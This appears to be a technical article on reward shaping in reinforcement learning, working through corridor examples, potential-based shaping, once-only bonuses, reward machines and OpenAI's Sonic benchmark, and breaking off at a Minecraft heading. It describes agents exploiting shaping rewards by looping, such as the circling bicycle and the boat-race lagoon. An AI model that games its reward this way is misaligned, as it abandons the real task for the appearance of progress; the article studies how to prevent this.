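# Repairing exploitable shaping rewards with once-only bonuses, added state and fading weights

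## Why shaping rewards are exploited and what a partial repair changes

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a reinforcement learning task so that an agent learns the task faster. The agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The base reward defines the task itself, such as winning a game or reaching a goal, and any reward the designer adds to it as guidance is a shaping reward.

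Shaping often works, but it also often backfires because the agent learns to collect the extra reward and neglects the task. A theorem from 1999 describes a form of shaping that cannot change which behaviour is best. Many designers use smaller repairs instead. They give each bonus only once, record in the agent's state that it was given, or reduce the shaping reward to zero during training.

### The learner and its reward

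*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a textbook-length overview, defines the standard terms. The state is the information the agent acts on, such as its position in a maze. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, either outright or by assigning a probability to each action. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state or runs out of time. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

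The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a reason to reach the reward sooner. The discount factor also determines how one large reward at the end compares with many small ones along the way. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

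Policy-gradient methods with a critic are a common family of learning algorithms. They train two functions together: the policy, and a critic that estimates V(s). After each move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic's estimate for s then moves a small step in the direction of δ. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic had predicted, and the algorithm raises the probability of that action in that state. If δ is negative, the algorithm lowers it. This error is a one-step estimate of what Murphy and others call the advantage, the benefit of an action over the policy's usual behaviour, though practical systems often average over several steps. Because r is the sum of base and shaping reward, a point for passing a checkpoint changes the policy in the same way as a point for winning.

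### Why designers add rewards, and how a loop arises

A base reward that matches the true goal is often sparse. Booth, Knox and colleagues give the typical form as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and note that experts usually replace it with a denser reward found by ad hoc trial and error. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a robot arm that may register success only after it has reached for, grasped and placed an object. An untrained policy almost never completes that sequence by chance, so δ stays near zero and the agent learns almost nothing. Adding a shaping reward F for the intermediate steps means the agent trains on R + F, while the designer still judges it on the base reward R alone. The agent can then exploit F by increasing R + F without increasing R.

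The best-known example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward while it approached the goal and losing none while it retreated. Circles of a certain size are also physically stable for a bicycle, so this behaviour helped the agent stay upright as well.

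Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, reduces the problem to a bicycle on a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up the bicycle, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going one step forward and one step back earns 1 point. This is a bonus loop, a cycle of actions that ends where it began and has a positive shaping reward, so the agent can gain by repeating it. With no discount, every extra round trip before the finish adds a point, so there is no best moment to finish.

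Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. At γ = 0.99, riding back and forth forever is worth about 51 points, less than the goal. At γ = 0.999, it is worth about 501, five times the goal. Long tasks need a discount factor close to 1, because otherwise a distant base reward would count for almost nothing, but a factor that high also makes looping more rewarding. In long tasks, a learner can also settle into the loop even when the goal is worth more, because the loop gives reward from the first minutes of training, while the learner may not yet have received the base reward even once.

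Ng, Harada and Russell retold a similar story about a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball. In Murphy's account, such an agent might learn to alternate between touching and not touching the ball, without trying to win. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that scores targets hit rather than progress round the course. An agent playing it circled a lagoon, hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and averaged a score 20 percent above that of human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, reports that deep reinforcement learning agents still routinely find loopholes in their reward functions.

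### Potential-based shaping

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces the early failures to an asymmetry. When a designer pays a positive reward in one area and does not penalise departures from it, the agent profits by leaving and coming back. Potential-based shaping removes the asymmetry. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a rough measure of closeness to the goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns

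F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives the four positions in the bicycle row potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. This example has no discount, so a move forward still earns the extra 3, and a move back now loses an extra 3. One step forward and one back total −2, which is the penalty for two moves, as it was before shaping.

The same cancellation holds for any route through any set of states. Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

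[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. The starting term Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the potential of the final state is zero, the shaping total for the whole episode is −Φ(s₀), whether the agent goes straight to the goal, loops ten times on the way, or never reaches it. With a discount, a single lap of k moves from s back to s can still have a small nonzero shaping total, (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s). The rest of the episode cancels this exactly, because the lap also delays every later shaping reward by k steps.

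Violating the condition on the final state can change which ending is better. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first gives a base reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives 100 and has a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, the first state has the higher shaped reward. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whichever state an episode stops in, including a state where a time limit cuts the episode off. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

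By the 1999 theorem, if F has the potential-based form, R + F and R have the same optimal policies. The short proof in Klassen's lecture starts from the Bellman equation of the original task, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns it into the Bellman equation of the shaped task. The shaped value of every action in s is therefore its old value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for all the actions available in s, their ranking does not change. The identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by working out the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

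### Why engineers often leave it out

Any function is safe to use as a potential, but a useful one is hard to write. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere and becomes easy to learn. However, the optimal value function is what training is supposed to find. In a small grid world where moves succeed 80 percent of the time and each one loses a point, a designer can estimate it fairly well as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the agent must also collect numbered flags in order, the designer needs an estimate of the steps to the goal, a count of the flags collected so far, and a larger state to hold that count. Few designers could write a comparable estimate for a walking robot or a commercial video game.

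The guidance from potential-based shaping can also be weak. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) proves that an agent with this shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential can therefore be read as a first guess that experience corrects, which explains why it is harmless and why it may do little in a task where the agent needs steady encouragement over a long stretch. The proof covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action, so for large neural networks it is better taken as a guide to intuition than as an exact description.

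By the time someone notices a loop, the reward function may contain many terms that the team has tuned against one another. Jeon, Heim and colleagues observe in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) that naive shaping terms can conflict with the desired behaviour and produce erratic performance without proper tuning. Rewriting all the terms as one potential would mean repeating much of that tuning, so an engineer who has found one faulty bonus will usually change only that bonus.

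### The partial repairs, and two separate questions

A milestone bonus is a shaping reward for reaching an intermediate point, such as a checkpoint or an item. A once-only bonus gives this reward only the first time in each episode, so it resembles a potential-based reward that is never subtracted later. State augmentation adds a record of past events to the state. The simplest record is a visited flag, one bit that shows whether the agent has already received a particular bonus. Annealing lowers the shaping weight, the number that multiplies the shaping reward, during training, usually to zero, so that the last stage of training uses only the base reward.

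Once-only bonuses and state augmentation often have to be used together. A bonus given only on the first visit depends on history, but the standard model allows rewards to depend only on the current state and action. Without a flag recording the visit, the agent can stand at the same checkpoint in what looks like the same state and receive 5 points once and 0 the next time, so the critic can only learn some average of the two. Murphy notes that expanding the state to include the relevant past always restores the model's assumption.

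After any such repair there are two things to check. The first is whether the repaired reward still favours the wrong behaviour. This depends only on the reward function, so in a small task a designer can check it by hand, by calculating and comparing the returns of the plausible policies. Suppose a race gives a reward of 10 for finishing, a side road holds a once-only bonus of 20, and the time limit allows only one of the two. The agent can no longer collect the bonus in a loop, but the best policy still takes the side road and misses the finish.

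The other question is whether an already trained policy gives up the old behaviour, which depends on the learning algorithm and on what the agent experiences next. Grześ cites the standard result that Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values, converges to the optimal values from any starting point if the learning rate falls appropriately and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Policy-gradient agents have no such guarantee, since they learn mostly from the situations their current policy leads them into.

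Suppose a designer removes the bonus after an agent has settled into a loop. The critic still predicts the old reward, so the actual reward falls short, δ turns negative, and the looping actions lose probability. After enough updates, the critic's predictions fall too. If the base reward is sparse and the agent never reaches it, δ is then close to zero for every action the agent tries, and the algorithm has almost nothing left to learn from. Any looping that remains is an exploit habit, meaning behaviour that the agent learned because it earned shaping reward and that persists after the reward has gone. Useful skills can be lost through the same process. An agent that learned to balance a bicycle for a shaping reward may stop balancing when that reward disappears, unless the base reward has by then become enough to sustain the skill.

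## A corridor with a checkpoint: the once-only bonus worked through by hand

A six-cell corridor is small enough for a reader to calculate every return by hand, and it shows most of what a once-only bonus can and cannot repair. The cells are numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 5, the goal, gives a base reward of 10 and ends the episode. Cell 2 is a checkpoint, and entering it gives a milestone bonus b, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the t-th reward from now is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ⁻¹.

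### What the loop is worth

An agent standing on the checkpoint is three steps from the goal, so walking there is worth 10 × 0.99² = 9.80. It can also step off the checkpoint and back on for ever. The bonus then arrives on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on:

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7

The loop is worth five times as much as the goal. Eleven round trips, or 22 steps, already bring in 9.87, so a time limit would have to be very tight to remove the incentive to loop.

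Shrinking the bonus stops the looping only if b is below about 0.197, because looping for ever beats walking out when 49.7b is more than 9.80. Plans that mix the two have the same threshold. One round trip before leaving earns 0.99b and delays the goal by two steps, which lowers the value of walking out by 9.80 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.195. If one round trip raises the return, so does the next, and the best policy therefore either never loops or loops for ever.

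Even below the threshold, a learner may settle for small rewards that arrive early and often. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember which tiles were safe. The reward for success was 1. In one variant the agent also received about 0.0008 each time it re-entered a tile it already knew. At their discount of 0.995, collecting that extra reward forever would total about 0.16, so it could not change the best policy. Across ten runs each, five kinds of network with memory reached success rates of 14 to 20 percent without the extra reward and 2 to 7 percent with it.

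### Paying once, and the side alley

If the checkpoint gives its bonus only on the first entry in each episode, stepping off and back on earns nothing, whatever the size of b, and every round trip reduces the value of the goal to the agent by 2 percent. Under the best policy from cell 0, the agent walks straight to the goal, collects the bonus on the way and earns 0.99 + 9.61 = 10.60.

This repair works so cleanly because the checkpoint lies on the route. Suppose instead that it lies at the end of a two-step side alley that opens at cell 2. Walking straight to the goal takes five steps and is worth 10 × 0.99⁴ = 9.61. The detour reaches the checkpoint on step 4 and the goal on step 9:

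0.99³b + 10 × 0.99⁸ = 0.970b + 9.23

The detour gives a higher shaped return than the direct route when b is above about 0.39. With b = 1, the agent takes nine steps instead of five, which raises its shaped return from 9.61 to 10.20 but lowers its base return to 9.23. The once-only rule removes the loop, but the bonus still changes the best route.

The smallest bonus that will draw the agent into the alley shrinks as the task gets longer. If the goal lies 100 steps beyond the mouth of the alley, its discounted value at the mouth is 3.70. A four-step detour lowers that value by only 0.146, so a bonus of 0.15 is enough to draw the agent in. Designers usually add milestone bonuses to long tasks with a distant base reward, and these are the tasks in which a small bonus most easily distorts the route.

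### Why the flag belongs in the state

Without a visited flag, the critic can't distinguish entries that earn the bonus from those that don't, so it averages them. Suppose the checkpoint is back in cell 2, as in the original corridor, and the agent enters it from cell 1 four times in an episode. The agent receives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the critic learns the average, 0.25. The first entry then looks better than expected and the other three look worse, although the agent made the same choice each time.

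The average bonus can even keep the agent looping. A learner that updates from one step to the next, like the one behind the error δ, uses this average to judge a round trip from cell 2 to cell 1 and back. At an average of 0.25, the trip seems to gain 0.2475 and lose 0.195, so the learner favors it even though the bonus has already been given. The estimate turns negative only when the agent enters the checkpoint about six times per episode, which lowers the average below 0.197. Learners that use the total reward of whole episodes do not make this mistake, because extra trips do not raise the total.

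The alley poses a harder problem because the best route passes through cell 2 twice. The agent must turn into the alley the first time and continue to the goal the second time. It also passes through the alley's first cell twice, once going in and once coming out. A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action in a given cell, so it either ignores the alley or never leaves it.

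Choosing actions at random helps very little. With b = 1, the best action probabilities at those two cells give a value of about 9.82 from cell 2, compared with 9.80 for ignoring the alley. An agent whose state includes a visited flag can get 10.40, because "cell 2, bonus not yet collected" and "cell 2, bonus collected" are separate states in which it can act differently.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, make the same argument for bonuses given the first time an agent sees each state. They call this a salesman reward, after the travelling salesman who has to visit every city. If the visit counts are hidden, the task is partially observable, meaning that the agent cannot see everything that determines its reward, and an optimal policy without memory is not guaranteed to exist. They therefore include the counts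 in the agent's input. They report better exploration with three families of bonus, in settings that include 3D navigation and tasks with image input. The larger state is a drawback, but they hypothesize that neural networks cope better with more states than with a reward that keeps changing.

If the world is deterministic and the start is fixed, the state can include the time step instead of a flag. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best policy without memory then does as well as the best policy with memory. In the corridor, the agent enters the alley at cell 2 after two steps and goes right at cell 2 after six. If moves sometimes fail, the agent may be in cell 2 after six steps without having reached the checkpoint, so the time step no longer determines the right move. A recurrent network, which carries information from step to step,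 can also learn to remember the visit, but it has to learn this while the rewards it trains on are still inconsistent.

### What a potential takes back

With the flag in the state, a designer can write the bonus as potential-based shaping and see exactly where the two differ. Let the potential be b while the flag is up and zero otherwise, and let it be zero in the goal state. The shaping formula then gives the following rewards:

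- On the step that raises the flag, 0.99b − 0 = 0.99b.
- On each later step with the flag up, 0.99b − b = −0.01b.
- On the final step into the goal, 0 − b = −b.

If the flag goes up on step m and the episode ends on a later step N, the discounted total is

γᵐb − (γᵐ − γᴺ⁻¹)b − γᴺ⁻¹b = 0

For the alley detour with b = 1, shaping adds 0.961 to the return on step 4, then subtracts 0.038 over steps 5 to 8 and 0.923 on step 9. These amounts sum to zero, so the detour keeps its base return of 9.23 and the direct route has the higher return. A once-only bonus adds 0.970 on step 4, and nothing later cancels it.

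The deduction at the end depends on setting the potential to zero in the goal state, as Grześ requires. If the designer forgets, the shaping adds γᴺb to an episode that ends with the flag up. The detour is then worth 9.23 + 0.914b and is the better route for any b above about 0.41, almost the same threshold as for the once-only bonus. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues that a designer may want to keep this term, because giving up the guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged can speed up learning more. Its method trains on the biased reward but includes a procedure to recover the optimal policy. A designer who uses a once-only bonus also gives up the guarantee for faster learning, usually without such a procedure.

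Some systems give a bonus only once and later subtract it. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) trained agents to follow instructions such as "put the purple ball next to the blue key" in a simple grid world, with a bonus for completing simpler subtasks such as going to the ball. Each subtask earned a bonus at most once per episode. The paper cites Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle as the behaviour this limit was meant to avoid. When an episode succeeded, *ELLA* subtracted the bonuses from the reward on the last step, after scaling each one up to cancel the discounting since it was given. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 given on step 4 would reduce the reward at the goal on step 9 from 10 to 8.95.

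This scheme lets an agent that fails keep its bonuses, which encourages it early in training, when almost every episode fails. The scheme only works if the bonuses stay small relative to the base reward. In the corridor, if b exceeded 9.9, an agent that took the checkpoint and never went to the goal would do better than one that reached the goal.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, or PBIM, goes further and cancels the bonus in every episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how PBIM subtracts all the accumulated bonus at the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also allows potentials that depend on an arbitrary set of variables, including a flag or any longer record of the episode. The final penalty can be large. At a discount of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 collected 500 steps before the end takes a penalty of about 152.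 The flag potential spreads the cancellation over the whole episode by subtracting 0.01 per step, which leaves only 1 to subtract at the end.

The table gives the returns from cell 0 in the alley version with b = 1.

| Reward | Straight to the goal | Detour, then the goal | Step on and off the checkpoint for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 9.61 | 9.23 | 0 |
| Bonus on every entry | 9.61 | 10.20 | 48.76 |
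| Once-only bonus | 9.61 | 10.20 | 0.97 |
| Once-only bonus, repaid after a success | 9.61 | 9.23 | 0.97 |
| Flag potential, zero at the end | 9.61 | 9.23 | 0 |

### When the missing repayment does no harm

A once-only bonus that the agent collects on step m adds bγᵐ⁻¹ to the base return. Take two routes, A and B, where A has the higher base return G. The bonus makes B look better if

b(γᵐᴮ⁻¹ − γᵐᴬ⁻¹) > G(A) − G(B)

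where mA and mB are the steps on which each route passes the milestone. A route that never passes it has a bonus term of zero.

If both routes pass the milestone on the same step, the left side is zero and no bonus of any size can reverse the order. If A never passes it, the whole bonus counts for B, as in the alley. If the routes reach the milestone d steps apart, the left side is at most b(1 − γᵈ), roughly 0.01 × b × d for small d. For example, if A reaches the milestone on step 8 and the goal on step 10, while B reaches the milestone on step 2 and the goal on step 12, the bonus must exceed 3.1 before B ranks above A. This is about eight times the threshold in the alley.

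So the omission is harmless when every good route passes the milestone at about the same time. The original corridor meets this condition because the fastest way to the goal is also the fastest way to the checkpoint. Where outcomes are random, the condition applies to the average of γᵐ⁻¹ over episodes. Before training, a designer can check this by asking whether an expert would ever finish the task well without reaching the milestone, or would reach it much later than a poor player does.

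### How the state grows

One flag doubles the number of states, so k independent milestones, each with its own flag, multiply it by 2ᵏ. Ten checkpoints in the six-cell corridor would give 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 combinations of cell and flags, and thirty would give more than six billion. A tabular learner has to learn each combination separately. A neural network needs only k extra inputs, though it still has to learn from experience how the flags should change its behaviour.

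The record can be much smaller if the agent has to reach the checkpoints in a fixed order. A single counter from 0 to k then records its progress through k checkpoints, so ten checkpoints need 11 values. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) distinguishes totally ordered subgoals, which form a single chain, from partially ordered ones, which allow several continuations. In both cases the agent has to achieve each subgoal only once, so its record only moves forward.

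Wang, Poloczek and Jiang (2019), in *Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design*, built such a counter for agents that practise in sample environments before facing a new one. Each value of the counter has its own potential, highest at the next subgoal, and only the current value's potential produces reward. The potential changes whenever the agent reaches a subgoal, so the terms do not cancel across the switch as they would in ordinary potential-based shaping. What remains acts as a once-only bonus for each subgoal. Wang and colleagues guard against the resulting bias by searching over possible subgoal designs and comparing them by the base reward that the trained agent collects.

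### Reward machines

A visited flag is the smallest example of a more general device, the reward machine. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states, including one starting state, with a rule that moves the machine between states when certain events occur and a rule that sets the reward for each move. A separate labelling function recognises the events, such as entering a checkpoint.

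For the corridor, the machine needs an "unpaid" state, a "paid" state and an end state. Entering the checkpoint in "unpaid" gives a reward of b and moves the machine to "paid", where entering the checkpoint again gives nothing. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 from either state and moves the machine to its end state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that pairing the environment state with the machine state gives an ordinary Markov decision process, in which every policy earns the same return as in the original task. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore work on the pair.

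The machine can represent any finite record. In one of their examples, an agent in an office must deliver both coffee and mail, in either order, and the machine has one state for carrying neither, one for coffee only, one for mail only and one for both. If the agent must pass five points along a track in order, the machine needs a chain of six states. A machine can also reward the first three visits to a place and give nothing for later ones. It cannot keep an unlimited count, because it has finitely many states. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to machines with a stack, a simple form of unbounded memory.

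*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) also reduces the training that the extra states require. After each real step, its algorithm works out what the reward and next machine state would have been from every machine state, and trains on all of them. In the corridor, one step onto the checkpoint would teach the agent both that the first entry earns the bonus and that a later one does not. A simulated two-legged runner that had to go back and forth between two points completed about nine laps in 1,000 steps after training on these extra experiences. The same base algorithm, given the environment and machine states but not the extra experiences, was no better than random after 30 million steps.

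Their experiments also show what happens when an agent hurries to a milestone without regard to what comes next. One variant learns a separate policy for each move of the machine and gives each policy a bonus for completing its own move as soon as possible. In the office, the coffee policy goes to the nearest coffee station even when another one lies on a shorter route overall. The runner sprints to each turning point, overshoots, and completes about six laps. This variant often learned faster at first and then settled on a worse policy. It is a hierarchical method, not a plain once-only bonus, but it makes the error that the timing condition predicts. The same variant did best on the track with five ordered points, where reaching each point quickly is also the best way to reach the last.

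The 2020 work also puts a potential on the machine's states. In a coffee-delivery task with a discount of 0.9, the automatically computed potentials give the agent 0.09 for each step before it has coffee, 0.1 for each step after, and 0.9 for ending the episode by breaking a decoration before it has coffee. The discounted shaping total is always 0.9, whether the agent delivers the coffee, breaks a decoration or wanders forever, so the ranking of policies does not change, even though these rewards look wrong, especially the one for breaking a decoration. The drawback is that the shaping gives weaker guidance. It helped standard learners in small grid worlds but gave no benefit in the continuous tasks, and in one of them it made every method worse when the agent had to learn several tasks at once.

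### When repeats should be worth less

In some tasks, rewarding something only once is part of the true goal. For example, a drone that surveys gorilla nests gains little from photographing the same area again. Prajapat and colleagues describe such tasks with submodular rewards. A reward on sets of visited states is submodular if adding a new state to a set increases the reward at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. The once-only bonus is a simple case, because the first visit to the checkpoint adds b and later visits add nothing. In Prajapat and colleagues' item-collection example, the agent is rewarded for at most a fixed number of items from each group.

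Flags could make this reward depend only on the current state, but recording every visited place makes the state space grow exponentially. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best, even in deterministic worlds. This is a worst-case result, and they also propose a practical policy-gradient algorithm that credits each action with the additional reward its new states bring, given what the agent has already visited. Under restrictive assumptions about the environment, this algorithm reaches at least about 63 percent of the best possible value.

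None of this matters much with a handful of checkpoints. But if a designer gives a once-only bonus for every cell of a large map, the flags that make the reward consistent also turn the problem into one of choosing the best tour.

### A navigation reward repaired with one number

Designers can also apply the once-only rule to progress toward a goal. Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, trained simulated robots to cross mazes. They first built a graph of collision-free waypoints covering the whole maze and calculated each waypoint's distance to the goal. The agent received a small reward whenever it came within reach of a waypoint closer to the goal than any it had already reached in that episode. It received a penalty for hitting an obstacle and a far larger reward for arriving at the goal than for any single waypoint.

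Luo and Cai prove that this reward does not fit the standard model if the state contains only the robot's position and motion, because the same waypoint earns a reward only on the first visit. They then add the closest distance so far, D_min, to the state. The reward now depends only on the current state, D_min and the next state. One number is enough for a whole maze of waypoints because distance puts them in order, as a counter does for a chain of checkpoints.

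With this reward, a simulated quadrotor and a ground vehicle succeeded in nearly all test runs, including mazes in which the designers had blocked some of the doors. An earlier method that rewards progress along one planned path did equally well when that path was open, but failed completely when blocked doors cut it. Two curiosity-based bonuses and a simple distance-based reward failed in both cases. The comparison supports the reward as a whole, but Luo and Cai did not train an agent on the same reward with D_min hidden, so the results do not show how much showing the agent D_min contributed.

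Their claim that the reward leaves the best policy unchanged is less convincing. The proof tries to write the reward as potential-based shaping with a discount of 1, while the experiments use 0.99. Its potential is high only on a step where D_min has just improved, so the shaping formula would take the reward back on the next step without progress. The experiments never take it back. Their reward is a sequence of once-only bonuses, so the timing condition applies. The distortion is probably small, since every route to the goal has to reduce the distance, but a route that touches more waypoints still earns more.

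### What a reset does to the flags

Flags normally clear at the start of each episode, which makes every bonus available again. This is harmless as long as the learner assigns zero value to the end of an episode. An agent that enters the corridor's checkpoint and then quits receives 0.99b and gives up the goal. But some designers train on a stream of episodes as one continuing task, so the value of the next episode affects the decision to end this one.

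Suppose an agent in the original corridor can quit in one step. It can then collect the bonus every three steps, which is worth 33.3b over an endless stream of episodes. With the goal five steps from the start and b = 1, finishing every episode is worth 216, so quitting is a poor choice. With the goal 200 steps away, finishing is worth only 1.56 + 1.14b, so quitting is worth more for any b above about 0.05. The once-only rule stops the agent from looping within an episode, but the agent can still loop by quitting and starting a new one.

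Keeping the record for the whole of training would block this exploit. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes count-based exploration bonuses, which decrease with the number of times the agent has visited a state. If the count carries over between episodes, a checkpoint entered a thousand times gives a very small bonus, however often the agent restarts. But the same cell then gives a different bonus late in training than early on, and unless the agent can see the count, the critic is again averaging over bonuses it cannot tell apart.

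## Sonic and Minecraft: games that pay for each advance once

Luo and Cai's maze reward tracked a single number, the closest distance so far. OpenAI had trained agents on Sonic the Hedgehog in 2018 with a similar reward, based on the furthest point reached. Minecraft, in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools, is a harder case because progress means obtaining items, and players use up many of them along the way.

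### Sonic: a reward for beating the furthest point

Sonic is a running and jumping game whose levels end far to the right of the start. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned 58 levels from three Sonic games into a benchmark, with 47 for training and 11 for testing. OpenAI used it for its Retro Contest the same year. An agent earns points for moving right and loses the same number for moving back the same distance. Reaching the end of a level brings the total to 9,000, and finishing quickly adds up to 1,000 more.

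Apart from discounting, this signed reward is already potential-based, with the position as the potential, so running back and forth earns nothing. The reward causes problems in levels where the agent has to go back before it can go forward. In one level of the Labyrinth Zone, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds (300 to 450 steps at 15 steps a second) retreating and returning before making any new progress.

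The signed reward makes such a detour a net loss at a discount of 0.99, which Nichol and colleagues use for one of their agents. Suppose Sonic retreats from a dead end for 150 steps, losing 1,000 points, and takes another 150 steps to win them back. After discounting, the retreat loses 519 points and the return regains only 115, because it comes later. Rewards beyond the dead end are 300 steps away and count for 4.9 percent of their value, so the agent would need more than 8,200 points on the very next step to make up the difference. A whole level gives only 9,000 for distance, spread over many steps. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stand still at the dead end.

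The obvious fix is to drop the penalty for moving left, but that recreates the circling bicycle of Randløv and Alstrøm. Nichol and colleagues instead put a wrapper, a layer of code between the game and the agent, around each level. The wrapper stores the furthest position M of the current episode and, when Sonic moves to position x, gives

reward = max(0, x − M)

It then sets M to x if x is larger. In the table, Sonic reaches a dead end at 30, goes back to 10, and takes another path forward to 40.

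| Move | New position | Signed reward | Reward for every move right | Reward for a new furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 40 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If Sonic had run back and forth between positions 20 and 30 ten more times, the reward for every move right would have added 100 points, and the other two rewards would have added nothing. Under the wrapper, the agent loses no reward on the long detour from the earlier example, and whatever lies beyond it still has a small positive value, so going round is now better than standing still. But the agent still has to find the way round without any reward for 300 steps. Nichol and colleagues point out that the new reward gives no information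 about when or how to go backwards.

The training reward also differs slightly from the benchmark's score, because its total depends on the furthest point the agent reaches, while the score depends on where the episode ends. An agent that reaches 30, retreats to 10 and loses its life there gets a total training reward of 30 but a score of 10.

The agent can't see its furthest position, because it receives only the screen, a colour image of 320 by 224 pixels. In the table, Sonic moves from 20 to 30 twice, perhaps with almost the same screen both times, and earns 10 the first time and 0 the second. The critic can only average the two, as in the corridor without a flag. The screen may show signs of an earlier visit, such as missing rings. Luo and Cai's remedy, putting the record in the state, would have required one extra number here. The omission probably does little harm on open stretches,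 because Sonic passes each point once. It matters most at dead ends, where the agent covers the same ground repeatedly and which the wrapper is meant to fix.

Nichol and colleagues report "a sizable performance boost" from the wrapper but give no figures. Agents still scored well below people on the test levels. Each agent had a million steps on each one, about 18 hours of play. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 1,489 points, and Rainbow, which learns action values, averaged 2,749. PPO averaged 3,128 when it had first practised on the training levels. Four people with an hour on each test level averaged 7,438.

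The first act of the Hydrocity Zone looks like a dead end that the wrapper did not solve. All three Rainbow runs finished at 867.2 points, as did the three that had practised on other levels, which suggests that every run stopped at the same obstacle. JERK, a scripted method that ignores the screen, averaged 2,613 there. It runs right for 100 steps, and if its total has not risen, it runs left for 70 steps, jumping as it goes, and tries again. Like the wrapper, JERK keeps a record of the furthest advance, because it cuts each attempt at its best point and replays the most successful ones, but its designers also wrote the retreat into the script.

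These scores also depend on how well agents transfer skills between levels, so they are a poor measure of the reward alone. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later reported that agents struggled to generalise from the few Sonic training levels and that progress on the benchmark was hard to measure.

### Minecraft: paying for items

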